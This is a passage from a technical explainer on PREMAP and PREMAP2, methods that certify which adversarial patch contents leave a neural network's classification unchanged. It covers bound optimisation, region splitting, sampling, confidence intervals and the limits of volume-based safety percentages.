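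The inside-or-outside test jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Replacing it with a sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), makes the change gradual. A sample with a smooth minimum of −0.1 counts as 0.48 of a point, one at 0.1 as 0.52, and one at 2 as 0.88.

Combining the two replacements gives a simple estimate of the volume from N samples:

volume ≈ (vol(C)/N) × the sum over all samples x of 1/(1 + e^(−low₁(x)) + … + e^(−low_K(x))).

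PREMAP computes how this estimate changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that increases it, and repeats. If a step takes a slope below 0 or above 1, PREMAP resets it to that limit. For an over-approximation, PREMAP computes the estimate from the upper bounds and moves the slopes in the direction that decreases it. In both two-pixel examples with an adjustable slope, given enough samples, this moves α towards 1, the best value, from any starting value above 0.

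Each inequality has its own set of slopes. If all 900 neurons of the fully connected traffic-sign network were unstable, its 42 inequalities would have 37,800 slopes in total. PREMAP adjusts them together because an image counts only if it satisfies every inequality, so a better bound against one rival class does not help if the image still fails against another. The smooth minimum reflects this by giving the most influence at each sample to the inequality with the lowest value there.

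### Why poor optimisation cannot make a bound false

The optimisation is approximate because the samples may miss important parts of the region, the smooth formula only approximates the true volume, and the steps may end at a local optimum. These approximations do not affect the guarantee, because the line αz lies on or below the ReLU over the whole interval for every α between 0 and 1. Every combination of allowed slopes therefore gives valid bounds, and the samples only help to choose among them.

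A bad choice of α leads to a smaller under-approximation or a larger over-approximation. In the example with the bright margin, stopping at α = 0.5 would certify only x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.6. This region is a third of the preimage, but every image in it keeps its class. The user can stop the optimisation at any time, even after a single step, and keep the result. These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, so a computer's rounding could in principle matter for an image right on the boundary.

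The same reasoning covers the multipliers β, further adjustable numbers that PREMAP introduces once it has split a region.

### The bounds for the car park

The car-park network has two inputs, so its bounds can be drawn as lines. Lot 1, the lower left quadrant, has three rivals. After optimising the slopes over the full 2-by-2 square, Zhang and colleagues obtained these conditions:

| Rival | Condition for the under-approximation | Condition for the over-approximation |
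|---|---|---|
| Lot 2 | x₂ ≥ 4.13x₁ − 2.99 | x₂ ≤ −12.23x₁ + 15.18 |
| Lot 3 | x₂ ≤ 0.32x₁ + 0.64 | x₂ ≤ −0.01x₁ + 1.18 |
| Lot 4 | x₂ ≤ −1.08x₁ + 1.97 | x₂ ≤ −1.06x₁ + 2.24 |

The two steep lines, against lot 2, approximate the quadrant's right side. The lines against lot 3 approximate its top, and those against lot 4 pass near its upper right corner. The under-approximation misses the position (0.1, 0.9), which fails only the condition against lot 3. At x₁ = 0.1, that condition requires x₂ to be at most 0.67.

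Optimising the slopes increased the under-approximation's area from about 0.60 to 0.65 and reduced the over-approximation's area from about 1.54 to 1.39.

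## Splitting the region to tighten the bounds

A single pair of linear bounds has to hold over the whole input region, and many neurons are unstable over a large region. PREMAP reduces the error by dividing the region into subregions and computing new bounds for each. The neurons' incoming values vary less within a subregion, so fewer neurons are unstable, and those that remain unstable have shorter intervals and smaller errors.

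### The refinement loop

PREMAP starts with one polytope for the whole region and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the subregion where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume.
2. Split it in two.
3. Compute bounds for each half and optimise them.
4. Replace the old polytope with the two new ones.

The loop stops when the approximation ratio reaches a target or the program hits a limit on time or iterations. Björklund and colleagues usually set the target at 0.9 for under-approximations and 1.1 for over-approximations, with a limit of ten minutes. Each pass replaces one subregion with two, so 100 passes leave 101 subregions, which do not overlap and together fill the original region. Their polytopes form a valid approximation after every pass, so stopping early is safe too.

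For step 1, PREMAP estimates the difference in volume from random samples. For an under-approximation, it counts the samples that keep their class but lie outside the polytope. Suppose one subregion fills half of the input region, and 60% of its samples keep their class but only 50% lie inside the polytope. The missing part is 5% of the input region. A second subregion fills only a tenth of the input region, but 90% of its samples keep their class and only 10% lie inside the polytope. The missing part is 8% of the input region, so PREMAP splits this smaller subregion first. For an over-approximation, it counts the samples that lie inside the polytope but change class. A poor estimate may lead PREMAP to split the wrong subregion, but the bounds remain valid.

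The order in which subregions are split greatly affects the number of polytopes and the time needed. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska compared this rule with picking subregions at random on five small control tasks. Their rule needed an average of 52 polytopes and 60 seconds, compared with 246 polytopes and 243 seconds for random selection. On the hardest task, random selection reached the iteration limit before meeting the target.

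### Finishing the two-pixel example

The first two-pixel example had the margin

g = 0.6 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and a single lower bound certified an area of 0.68 out of a preimage of 0.92. ReLU splitting divides the square by the sign of the neuron's incoming value, which means along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

In the darker half, where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, the neuron outputs 0 and the margin is 0.6 everywhere. PREMAP certifies this whole half, an area of 0.5. In the brighter half, the neuron passes its input on and the margin is 1.6 − x₁ − x₂. This is at least 0 where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.6, which covers an area of 0.42. The two areas add up to 0.92, the area of the exact preimage.

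Input splitting divides the range of one pixel instead. If the cut is at x₁ = 0.5, the neuron's incoming value lies between −1 and 0.5 in the left half. The upper line for this interval is (x₁ + x₂)/3, so the margin is at least 0.6 − (x₁ + x₂)/3. Since x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5 there, this bound is at least 0.1, and PREMAP certifies the whole left half. In the right half, the incoming value lies between −0.5 and 1, and PREMAP certifies only the part where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4.

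| Splits | Certified area | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| x₁ at 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| x₁ at 0.5, then x₂ at 0.5 in the right half | 0.92 | 1 |
| The neuron, at x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

The second cut is enough because it isolates the brightest quarter of the square, where the neuron is always active. In the other quarter on the right, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5, and the new bound is tight enough to certify that whole quarter.

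### Cutting inputs or splitting neurons

With input splitting, PREMAP cuts the range of one input at its midpoint. To choose the input, it tries every one, computes bounds for both halves and keeps the cut that gives the best total volume. A simpler rule is to cut the widest range. In the 2023 comparison, this rule needed more polytopes on average than the search (91 versus 52), but it was faster (46 seconds versus 60) because each search takes so long.

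Early in a run, the bounds can be so loose that no cut produces a non-empty under-approximation. Every candidate then scores zero, and the search has no basis for choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the volume with the smooth estimate they also use for optimising slopes, which scores a cut higher if it brings the bounds closer to certifying something. On the network that lands a simulated spacecraft, this change alone reduced the number of polytopes by 80.8%.

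They also compared the two kinds of split on three control networks, with a target ratio of 0.75. Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, has four inputs. Lunarlander, a spacecraft-landing task, and Dubinsrejoin, in which one aircraft rejoins another, have eight each.

| Task | Polytopes, input splitting | Polytopes, ReLU splitting | Time, input splitting | Time, ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
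| Lunarlander | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Input splitting needed far fewer polytopes because halving one input's range narrows the interval of every neuron that depends on it. This can stabilise many neurons at once, whereas a ReLU split directly stabilises only one. Input splitting was still slower on Lunarlander, where it spent much of its time trying out cuts.

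Input splitting is at a disadvantage on images. Suppose a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to the 27 free values of a 3 × 3 patch. Halving the range of one value shortens the neuron's interval by less than 2%. Halving all 27 ranges once produces 2²⁷ boxes, about 134 million, and for a 6 × 6 patch the number is about 3 × 10³². Zhang and colleagues also found that, on handwritten digits with 784 variable pixels, trying every cut in parallel to find the best one can easily exceed the memory of a graphics processor. ReLU splitting avoids both problems because it removes the error of a chosen neuron however many pixels feed into it.

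In PREMAP, the user picks one kind of split for the whole run. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks with a different activation function, makes this choice separately in every subregion. It finds a point that its bounds have not yet settled, selects the inequality with the widest gap between its two bounds there, and compares the best input split with the best neuron split for that inequality.

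### Keeping the split condition in the certificate

A bound that PREMAP computes for one side of a split may be false on the other side. In the darker half of the two-pixel square, the lower bound on the margin is the constant 0.6. Without the condition x₁ + x₂ < 1, the certificate would reduce to 0.6 ≥ 0, which is true for every image. It would wrongly cover the corner where both pixels are 1, where the real margin is −0.4 and the class changes.

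The condition therefore has to stay in the certificate. For a neuron in the first layer, the incoming value is a linear function of the pixels, so the condition is one more linear inequality and the certified piece is still a polytope. For a neuron in a later layer, the incoming value depends on earlier ReLUs, so the boundary z = 0 can bend.

Zhang and colleagues straighten the boundary. They compute linear functions that enclose the incoming value,

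low_z(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ up_z(x),

and use them to form the polytopes. For an under-approximation, the safe conditions are low_z(x) ≥ 0 on the active side and up_z(x) < 0 on the inactive side, because these imply z ≥ 0 and z < 0. Images between the two straight boundaries belong to neither piece and remain uncertified. An over-approximation has to cover every image, so it needs the looser conditions up_z(x) ≥ 0 and low_z(x) < 0. The two pieces then overlap between the boundaries.

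According to Zhang and colleagues, any linear function between low_z and up_z gives a valid boundary for forming disjoint polytopes. The polytopes are indeed disjoint, but this does not guarantee that the bounds hold inside them. A small network shows the difference:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), z = 0.5 − h, g = 0.2 − ReLU(z).

Where z is negative, the margin is 0.2, so the bound for that side certifies everything. The true boundary of that side is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The lower linear bound on z is 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is negative when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Using it as the boundary would certify x₁ = x₂ = 0.55, where z is 0.4 and the real margin is −0.2. The upper linear bound with slope 1 is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which gives the true boundary. An upper bound with another slope may certify less, but it cannot certify a harmful image.

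PREMAP2 defines each subregion using the exact conditions z < 0 and z ≥ 0. This is sound for both kinds of approximation and leaves no gaps or overlaps between subregions, but a subregion with a bent boundary is no longer a polytope. To check a sticker, a user has to run the network as far as the last split neuron, use the signs of the split neurons to find the right subregion, and then test that subregion's 42 inequalities. *BaB-prob* (2025), which splits neurons to bound the probability that a network satisfies a condition, also stores the complete list of signs that define each branch.

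### Multipliers that enforce a split

A split condition also contains information that ordinary linear bounds ignore. With h as before, consider the margin

g = 0.05 + ReLU(0.25 − h).

The margin is never below 0.05, and PREMAP can prove this without any split by using slope 0 for the second neuron's lower line. If it splits that neuron anyway, it certifies everything on the side where z = 0.25 − h is negative, because the margin there is 0.05. Where z is at least 0, the margin is exactly 0.3 − h. As in the earlier two-layer example, the linear bound on 0.3 − h certifies only x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6, although this side of the split extends to x₁ + x₂ = 1.25. The split therefore reduces the certified area from the whole square to 0.46.

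The bound is loose because the method has not used the condition that h is at most 0.25 here. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced a way to include it. On the side where z ≥ 0, they subtract βz from the lower bound, with any multiplier β ≥ 0. Since βz cannot be negative there, the result is still a valid lower bound:

g ≥ 0.3 − h − β(0.25 − h).

With β = 1, the two terms in h cancel and leave 0.05, so the whole side is certified again. On the side where z < 0, the method adds βz instead, which also cannot raise the bound.

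In a larger network, this happens during the backward pass. When the pass reaches a split neuron, the method either adds β to the coefficient of that neuron's incoming value or subtracts β from it, then continues to the earlier layers. In those layers, the changed coefficients can cancel or change sign, which removes or reduces relaxation errors. For an upper bound on the margin, the method reverses all the signs.

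Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary bound, and a badly chosen positive value gives a valid but loose one. PREMAP therefore adjusts the multipliers β together with the slopes α, using the same volume estimate. Zhang and colleagues could instead have used a linear-programming solver to recompute every neuron's limits after each split, but that takes two linear programs per neuron, or 1,800 for the fully connected traffic-sign network. Wang and colleagues proved that if those limits are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound on the output as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

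Enforcing the splits made yes-or-no verification much faster. On 100 problems with a small image network and a one-hour limit per problem, Wang and colleagues' verifier averaged 226 seconds and left 6% unfinished. The earlier verifier by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, which used similar bounds without enforcing the splits, averaged 695 seconds and left 17% unfinished. A better rule for choosing which neurons to split cut Wang and colleagues' average to 118 seconds.

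For preimages, the multipliers mainly help under-approximations, whose coverage rose from 16.5% to 75.1% in one test on handwritten digits. In over-approximations, the optimised multipliers almost always stayed close to 0 and had little effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the volume estimate is nearly flat around 0 there, which would leave the optimisation with almost no gradient to follow.

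### Guarantees about further splitting

Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never makes an under-approximation smaller, because the two new polytopes together contain the old one. In each subregion, the limits l and u on each neuron are at least as tight as before, so the lines that bound each ReLU are too. This makes the new lower bound at least as high as the old one at every image, so every image certified before the split is still certified.

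The appendix of *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* sets out the conditions for this result. Optimising the slopes breaks the guarantee, because the program maximises an estimate of the volume rather than the volume itself, and an optimisation step can make even the estimate worse. The guarantee can also fail if the program splits a neuron while neurons in earlier layers are still unstable. The margin 0.05 + ReLU(0.25 − h) is an example, since h was unstable when the program split the later neuron. Splitting in layer order would avoid this, but PREMAP chooses neurons from any layer.

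So the certified volume can shrink from one pass to the next, even though each approximation is still valid. A program could prevent this by keeping the old bounds wherever the new ones are worse, since bounds for a region also hold on every part of it.

Zhang and colleagues' completeness result is more robust. Once the program has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear within each subregion, so the upper and lower bounds both equal the true margins and the pieces together form the exact preimage. This holds regardless of earlier losses or the order of the splits. The result requires a piecewise linear network, such as one with ReLUs. For input splitting, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the results are sound.

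Completeness means that the program would eventually answer any question of the form "does at least 90% of this region keep its class?". But this can take a very long time, because the program may have to handle as many combinations of signs as an exact algorithm.

Some of those combinations are contradictory. For example, no image satisfies both x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ < 0.5, so two splits can leave an empty subregion. Ordinary linear bounds may not reveal this, so a yes-or-no verifier that relies on them can get stuck there. With multipliers, the lower bound for an empty subregion can grow without limit as β increases, which shows that the subregion is empty. Empty subregions only waste time in a preimage approximation, provided that the split conditions stay in the certificate.

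### Choosing the neuron

The original PREMAP splits the neuron that divides the samples most evenly. If p is the share of samples for which the neuron's incoming value is at least 0, its score is

1 − |2p − 1|.

An even division scores 1, and a division of 90 to 10 scores 0.2. PREMAP draws a fixed set of samples for splitting, so even divisions keep any subregion from running out of samples too soon. But the score is unrelated to how much the bounds will improve. A neuron that has no effect on the margins can divide the samples evenly, and splitting it would double the work without tightening the bounds.

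PREMAP2 measures the error that a split would remove. When a neuron's incoming value is negative, its true output is 0, but the linear bound on a margin still changes with that value. The size of this change depends on the coefficient that the neuron has in the bound. Björklund and colleagues combine four scores:

| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extra | the average error over the samples with a negative incoming value | 1 |
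| Area | the area between the bound and the true output, from l to 0 | 0.75 |
| Under | the error at the lowest possible incoming value, l | 0.5 |
| Gap | the height of the upper line above the ReLU at 0 | 0.25 |

The first three scores account for the neuron's effect on the margins, while the gap depends only on the neuron's own interval. PREMAP2 divides each score by its largest value among the neurons to put the scores on the same scale, then adds them.

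Björklund and colleagues chose the weights by testing many random combinations of ten candidate scores and measuring how much the approximation ratio improved per second. They fitted a statistical model to the results and took the combination with the highest predicted speed. The old balance score was associated with slower progress. The exact weights matter less, since the best combination of four scores had a predicted speed of 0.837 on their scale and the best of three had 0.832, each with an uncertainty of 0.010. They tuned the weights on the same kinds of task they used to evaluate PREMAP2, so the gain may be smaller on very different networks.

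### Passing a split back to earlier layers

Fixing the sign of one neuron restricts the whole network. After a split, PREMAP normally recomputes bounds only for the last layer, because optimising the multipliers for every layer is too slow. PREMAP2 also recomputes the limits l and u of the intermediate neurons, using plain linear bounds without multipliers.

It also works in the other direction, from the split neuron to the pixels. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1, and a neuron's incoming value is z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. On the side where z ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.5. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0.5, and the same holds for x₂. The split shrinks the box to a quarter of its area. Bounds for the smaller box are tighter, and the program wastes fewer samples on images outside the subregion.

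For a neuron in a later layer, PREMAP2 uses linear bounds on z in place of z itself. If z is at least 0, its upper bound must be too. For each pixel and each neuron in the earlier layers, PREMAP2 sets the other values to whatever makes this upper bound largest, then works out how far that pixel's or neuron's value can go before the bound turns negative. Where z < 0, it makes the lower bound as small as possible instead, and works out how far the value can go before that bound reaches 0.

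This step removes only images that contradict the split condition, so it is safe for both under- and over-approximations. It does not always narrow the pixel ranges. For example, on the other side of the same split, where x₁ + x₂ is below 1.5, each pixel can still take any value from 0 to 1.

### Shortcuts and batches

PREMAP2 saves more time by skipping the slow optimisation where it seems unnecessary. It uses samples to decide when to skip it, so each shortcut needs a separate check that it cannot create a false guarantee.

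When building an under-approximation, the program discards a subregion if none of its samples keep their class. This is safe because leaving out any harmless images the samples missed only makes the approximation smaller. When building an over-approximation, the program stops refining a subregion if all of its samples keep their class, and includes it whole. This is also safe because the whole subregion contains any part of the preimage that lies in it.

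Swapping the two rules could make both approximations wrong. If the under-approximation included a subregion because all its samples were harmless, it could certify a harmful image that was not sampled. If the over-approximation discarded a subregion because none of its samples were harmless, it could lead to a false proof that an unsampled harmless image changes its class.

PREMAP2 can also fix a neuron's sign without splitting on it when all the samples fall on the same side of the split. The other side may be very small, or it may be empty even though the bounds were too loose to show it. PREMAP2 can find all such neurons by running the samples through the network once, and it then fixes their signs together before optimising. This is sound for an under-approximation as long as the certificate keeps the sign conditions, because any image on the other side stays uncertified.

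An over-approximation has to include the missing side in full unless the program proves that it is empty. Samples cannot prove this, because 2,000 random samples will miss a side that holds a ten-thousandth of a subregion's volume about four times out of five. Björklund and colleagues do not explain how their shortcut treats the missing side in an over-approximation. A claim that some patch content cannot produce a given mistake would depend on that treatment.

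Processing subregions in batches carries no such risk, because each subregion has its own bounds and the results are the same as if the program had handled them one by one. The original PREMAP already bounds the two halves of a split in parallel, and PREMAP2 can also process several subregions at once. It may then work on subregions it would otherwise never have reached, but on hard problems it usually has to split them later anyway. Memory use grows in proportion to the batch size, which was two in Björklund and colleagues' experiments.

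### What the changes achieved

Björklund and colleagues switched off one improvement at a time on patches from three image datasets, leaving out cases that needed no splits. The new scores for choosing neurons helped most, and the shortcuts also made a clear difference. Tightening the bounds of neurons in other layers had only a minor effect because the extra computation used up much of the time it saved, especially in convolutional networks. They suggest switching it off for large convolutional networks. The pattern was similar for under- and over-approximations.

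They also compared PREMAP2 with the original PREMAP on the control tasks, using ReLU splitting and a ten-minute limit for both. On Lunarlander, PREMAP had reached a ratio of only 0.488 after 600 seconds and more than 4,900 passes. PREMAP2 reached the target of 0.75 in 30 seconds and 172 passes. It was also faster on the car park and on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, but PREMAP needed less than four seconds for each.

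Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU splitting is not the best choice for networks with so few inputs. Zhang and colleagues had already run the original PREMAP with input splitting on the same three input regions, and their results help in judging the improvement. The times come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Task | PREMAP, ReLU splitting | PREMAP2, ReLU splitting | PREMAP, input splitting |
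|---|---|---|---|
| Lunarlander | 0.488 in 600 s | 0.750 in 30 s | 0.751 in 48 s |
| Cartpole | 0.266 in 600 s | 0.776 in 21 s | 0.755 in 31 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.000 in 600 s | 0.465 in 596 s | 0.751 in 183 s |

PREMAP2 makes ReLU splitting competitive on Lunarlander and Cartpole, but on Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP with input splitting still performs much better. The Dubinsrejoin network has 8 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, and its output condition contains six inequalities. Over-approximating its preimage is much easier. With ReLU splitting, PREMAP reached the target of 1.25 in 221 seconds, and PREMAP2 reached it in about two.

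Higher targets are harder to reach with either kind of split. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of polytopes for Cartpole rose roughly in line with the target ratio, while for Dubinsrejoin it climbed steeply as the ratio approached 1. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), PREMAP with a 90% target on Dubinsrejoin covered 78.7% of the preimage after more than 650 seconds, using over 1,000 polytopes.

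## Measuring how much of the patch space is certified

PREMAP proves that every image in an under-approximation keeps its class, so it can prove that a particular patch is safe. But the coverage figures in these comparisons, which give the share of possible patches certified as safe, are estimates from random samples.

### What a proof about a proportion needs

A claim about a proportion can also be proved. Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property as the claim that a network gives the required output on at least a proportion p of the input region. For a patch with p = 0.9, the claim is that at least 90% of the possible contents, by volume, leave the class unchanged. An under-approximation that fills 90% of the region proves this, because the preimage is at least as large. An over-approximation cannot prove it, since it may include contents that change the class.

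The proof assumes that the under-approximation's exact volume is known. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)*, the program estimates the volume from samples. Once the estimate reaches the target, the program computes the exact volume with a geometry package, because sampling alone "cannot provide a sound guarantee". With this extra step, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska proved that the car-park network assigns lot 1 to at least 95% of the positions in that lot (the exact figure was 95.2%). They also proved that a collision-avoidance network gives the correct advice in at least 90% of a set of flight situations (90.8%). These problems have two and three free inputs, respectively.

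PREMAP's version of the procedure leaves out the exact check and returns "true" as soon as the estimate reaches the target, although its soundness proof still refers to the exact volume. Zhang and colleagues report 90.0% against a target of 90% on the pole-balancing and spacecraft-landing networks. If these figures are estimates from 10,000 samples, the number used in the 2023 experiments, the true shares could be about half a percentage point lower. The program returns "false" when it has split every neuron and the estimate is still below the target, so that answer could also be wrong if the true share is very close to the target.

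Exact volumes become hard to compute as the number of inputs grows, and even the smallest traffic-sign patch has 27 free values. The percentages for patches are therefore estimates.

A user can estimate the safe share without polytopes by running a few thousand random patch contents through the network and counting how many leave the predicted class unchanged. The polytopes add a guarantee for every patch content they contain, including those that nobody sampled.

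### Drawing samples from small subregions

The original PREMAP divides one fixed set of samples among the subregions. After ten even splits, each subregion has only about ten of 10,000 samples. That is too few to estimate its volume well, and the optimisation can fit the bounds to those ten samples while missing most of the subregion. PREMAP2 starts with 10,000 samples by default and draws more when a subregion has fewer than 2,000.

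The program begins with rejection sampling. It draws a random image from the box, runs it through the network and keeps it if the split neurons have the signs that define the subregion. The accepted images are spread evenly over the subregion, but they become rarer with each split. If each split halves the region, about one draw in 1,024 succeeds after ten splits, so collecting 2,000 samples takes about two million draws. After 20 splits, it takes about two billion.

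PREMAP2 then switches to hit-and-run sampling, which moves around inside a polytope:

1. Start from a point inside the polytope.
2. Choose a random direction.
3. Find where the line through the point in that direction leaves the polytope on each side.
4. Jump to a random point on the segment between these two exits, and repeat from there.

Suppose two pixels range from 0 to 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Rejection sampling accepts about one draw in eight. Hit-and-run picks a random direction at each step and moves to a random point along that line inside the polytope. From (0.8, 0.8), a horizontal direction lets x₁ range from 0.7 to 1.

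Consecutive points are correlated, so the program takes several steps between recorded samples. In *Novel Matrix Hit and Run for Sampling Polytopes and Its GPU Implementation*, Vazquez Corte and Montiel (2021) put the required number of steps at roughly the cube of the number of dimensions, provided the polytope has first been rescaled to a fairly round shape. By this rule, a 6 × 6 patch needs about 64 times as many steps per sample as a 3 × 3 patch. Long, thin polytopes are harder to sample. Vazquez Corte and Montiel propose running many walks at once on a graphics processor, which reduces the time per step but not the number of steps.

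Splits on later neurons can have bent boundaries, so PREMAP2 samples points by walking through a larger polytope built from linear bounds and rejects any point where a split neuron has the wrong sign.

### Confidence intervals

PREMAP2 estimates a subregion's volume by multiplying the fractions of samples that fall on its side of each successive split. If 1,100 of 2,000 samples fall on one side of the first split, and 900 of 2,000 on one side of the next, the resulting subregion fills 0.55 × 0.45, or about 25%, of the input region. Each fraction has a sampling error, which carries over to all the subregions produced by splitting that side further.

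Björklund and colleagues measure the combined error by bootstrapping. From the 2,000 samples at a split, the program draws 2,000 with replacement, so some samples repeat and others are left out, and recalculates the fraction. It does this, say, 1,000 times. Both sides of a split use the same redraws, so their fractions always add up to 1. The program then combines the first redraw from every split into one estimate for the whole approximation, the second into another, and so on. The middle 90% of these estimates form a 90% confidence interval.

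With 2,000 samples, about nine in ten of the intervals in the PREMAP2 patch tests were less than one percentage point wide. Simply counting how many of 2,000 images pass would give an interval about 2.2 points wide if 90% passed. PREMAP2's intervals are probably narrower partly because it starts with a larger sample, and partly because most of the preimages in these tests nearly fill the region, so almost every sample keeps its class and the estimate varies little.

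Björklund and colleagues also checked that the ordinary estimates fell within the intervals at least 90% of the time. Both the estimates and the intervals come from samples, so this check does not show how often the intervals contain the true volume. PREMAP2 optimises the bounds on the same samples that it uses to measure coverage, so the measured coverage can be too high. Bootstrapping does not reveal this error because it redraws from those samples.

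After the run, a user can estimate the coverage by drawing a million new images from the original box and counting how many belong to the certified set. At 90% coverage, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 0.06 percentage points.

### Shares of the preimage and shares of the region

The approximation ratio is relative to the preimage, so a high ratio does not mean that most patch contents are safe. If 40% of a patch's possible contents leave the predicted class unchanged, an under-approximation with a ratio of 0.9 certifies 0.9 × 40% = 36% of all possible contents.

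An over-approximation with a ratio of 1.1 fills 44% of the same region, so the remaining 56% provably changes the class. Together, the two approximations put the safe share between 36% and 44%. The next table shows the results at these two ratios, where PREMAP2 usually stops.

| Safe share of the region | Certified to keep the class | Certified to change the class | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 56% | 8% |
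| 80% | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0% | 14.5% |

In the last row, the whole region is only 1.05 times as large as the preimage, so it is already an acceptable over-approximation. The program stops at once without proving any content harmful. This happens whenever the safe share is above about 91%, and Björklund and colleagues found it often in their patch tests, especially with convolutional networks.

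In the car park example, PREMAP's refined under- and over-approximations for lot 1 had 0.957 and 1.092 times the volume of the true preimage. Since the true preimage is a quarter of the car park, the network assigns lot 1 to between 23.9% and 27.3% of all positions. These bounds are proven if both volumes are exact. Otherwise, they are subject to sampling error.

Published tables sometimes mix percentages with different denominators. In PREMAP's comparison with α,β-CROWN, one column lists 94.9% for the pole-balancing network, which is a share of the preimage, and 100% for a handwritten digit, which is a share of the input region.

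### An attacker needs only one patch

The main objection to these percentages is that an attacker chooses a patch deliberately rather than at random. An attacker who knows the network's weights can follow the gradient of its scores towards a harmful patch, even if 99.9% of possible patch contents are safe.

Percentages of volume are especially misleading in high dimensions. Suppose a 3 × 3 patch is harmful whenever each of its 27 values lies in a particular half of its range. An attacker could print the patch very imprecisely and still succeed, yet the harmful patches fill only 1 part in 2²⁷ of the region, less than a millionth of one percent. For a 6 × 6 patch, a harmful set that allows each value 90% of its range still fills only about 0.001% of the region.

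Random samples also look like coloured noise, very different from the stickers people make, because each pixel gets its own random colour. The chance that all 27 values of a 3 × 3 patch fall in the darkest fifth of their range, as they would for a black sticker, is about 1 in 10¹⁹. A network could misclassify every sign with a black sticker in that position and still have an estimated safe share of 100%.

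### When no sample fails

If all the samples keep their class, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width at 100%, because every redraw contains only successes. The rule of three gives a more useful limit. If a proportion q of the contents is harmful, the chance that none of n independent samples is harmful is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. With 2,000 samples and no failures, up to about 0.15% of the region could be harmful at 95% confidence. For a 3 × 3 patch with 256 levels per value, that is about 10⁶² contents.

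Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not show that the treatment never causes that side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups of patients, where n is the size of the subgroup. Likewise, if none of only 100 samples in a subregion fails, up to about 3% of that subregion could be harmful.

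The rule applies to PREMAP's result on the handwritten digit, where all 784 pixels could vary by up to 0.04. α,β-CROWN could not decide this case, while PREMAP's two polytopes covered 100% of the region "up to sampling error". The 2023 paper reports the same result with a sample size of 10,000, so the polytopes could have missed up to about 0.03% of the region even if the samples were independent of the optimisation.

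In 784 dimensions, 0.03% of the region can contain a large gap. A set that allowed every pixel 98.9% of its range would fill only about 0.017% of the region. So neither program settled whether every image keeps its class. When the pixels could vary by only 0.026, the verifier proved the whole region safe in 3.4 seconds, and PREMAP covered an estimated 100% with one polytope in 2.6 seconds.

### Proving that every content is safe

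Full robustness requires the certified pieces to cover the entire input region. This means the subregions must leave no gaps, and every lower bound on the margins must be at least 0 throughout each subregion.

This can be checked without samples by computing the exact minimum of each linear bound on the box, which is easy. If none of these minimums is negative, the whole box passes. If a subregion also has split conditions, requiring its whole box to pass is sufficient but may be too strict. A linear program or the multipliers β can take the conditions into account. If PREMAP's two polytopes for the digit passed this check and left no gap between them, that would settle the question the verifier left open.

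A run that stops at a ratio of 0.9 does not prove full robustness, because it may leave 10% of the patch contents uncertified even if all of them are safe. If all 2,000 samples keep their class, a user can be 95% confident that at most about 0.15% of the region is harmful, but has no proof for the uncertified 10%. To prove full robustness, the program has to continue until every subregion passes the check.

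Disproving it is much easier. One sampled patch that changes the class is a counterexample, and no further computation is necessary.

### Accidental damage and comparisons between networks

The certified share of the patch space is more useful when nobody is choosing the patch to exploit the network's weakest point, as with mud, peeling paint or bird droppings. It then matters how often such patches cause a mistake, as well as whether they ever could.

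*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about training. It describes training against the worst possible change as overly conservative and proposes "probabilistic robustness", which requires a network to withstand most changes rather than all of them. Tolerating a small proportion of errors eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images. This can be reasonable for accidental patches, but an attacker would look for the changes that still cause errors.

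The safe share can also help compare two networks on the same image and patch, or two patch positions on the same image. If one network's bracket lies entirely above the other's, its safe share is larger. The certified share alone can give the wrong order, because it also depends on how hard the network is to analyse. Suppose 99% of contents are safe for one network but the program certifies only 60%, while 90% are safe for another and the program certifies 85%. The second network would have the larger certified share despite having the smaller safe share.

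A network with a larger safe share is not necessarily harder to attack than one with a smaller share, since a search may quickly find harmful patch contents for both. The share gives the probability of surviving accidental damage only if that damage looks like random coloured noise.

### Giving some patches more weight

PREMAP2 lets the user replace the uniform distribution with a more realistic one. A function w gives each patch content x a weight of at least 0, and the estimated share becomes

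the sum of w(x) over the samples in the certified set, divided by the sum of w(x) over all samples.

PREMAP2 uses the weights to optimise the bounds, choose which subregion to split and decide when to stop. It therefore gives lower priority to certifying patch contents with low weights. The proofs do not depend on the weights, so every member of the certified set keeps its class.

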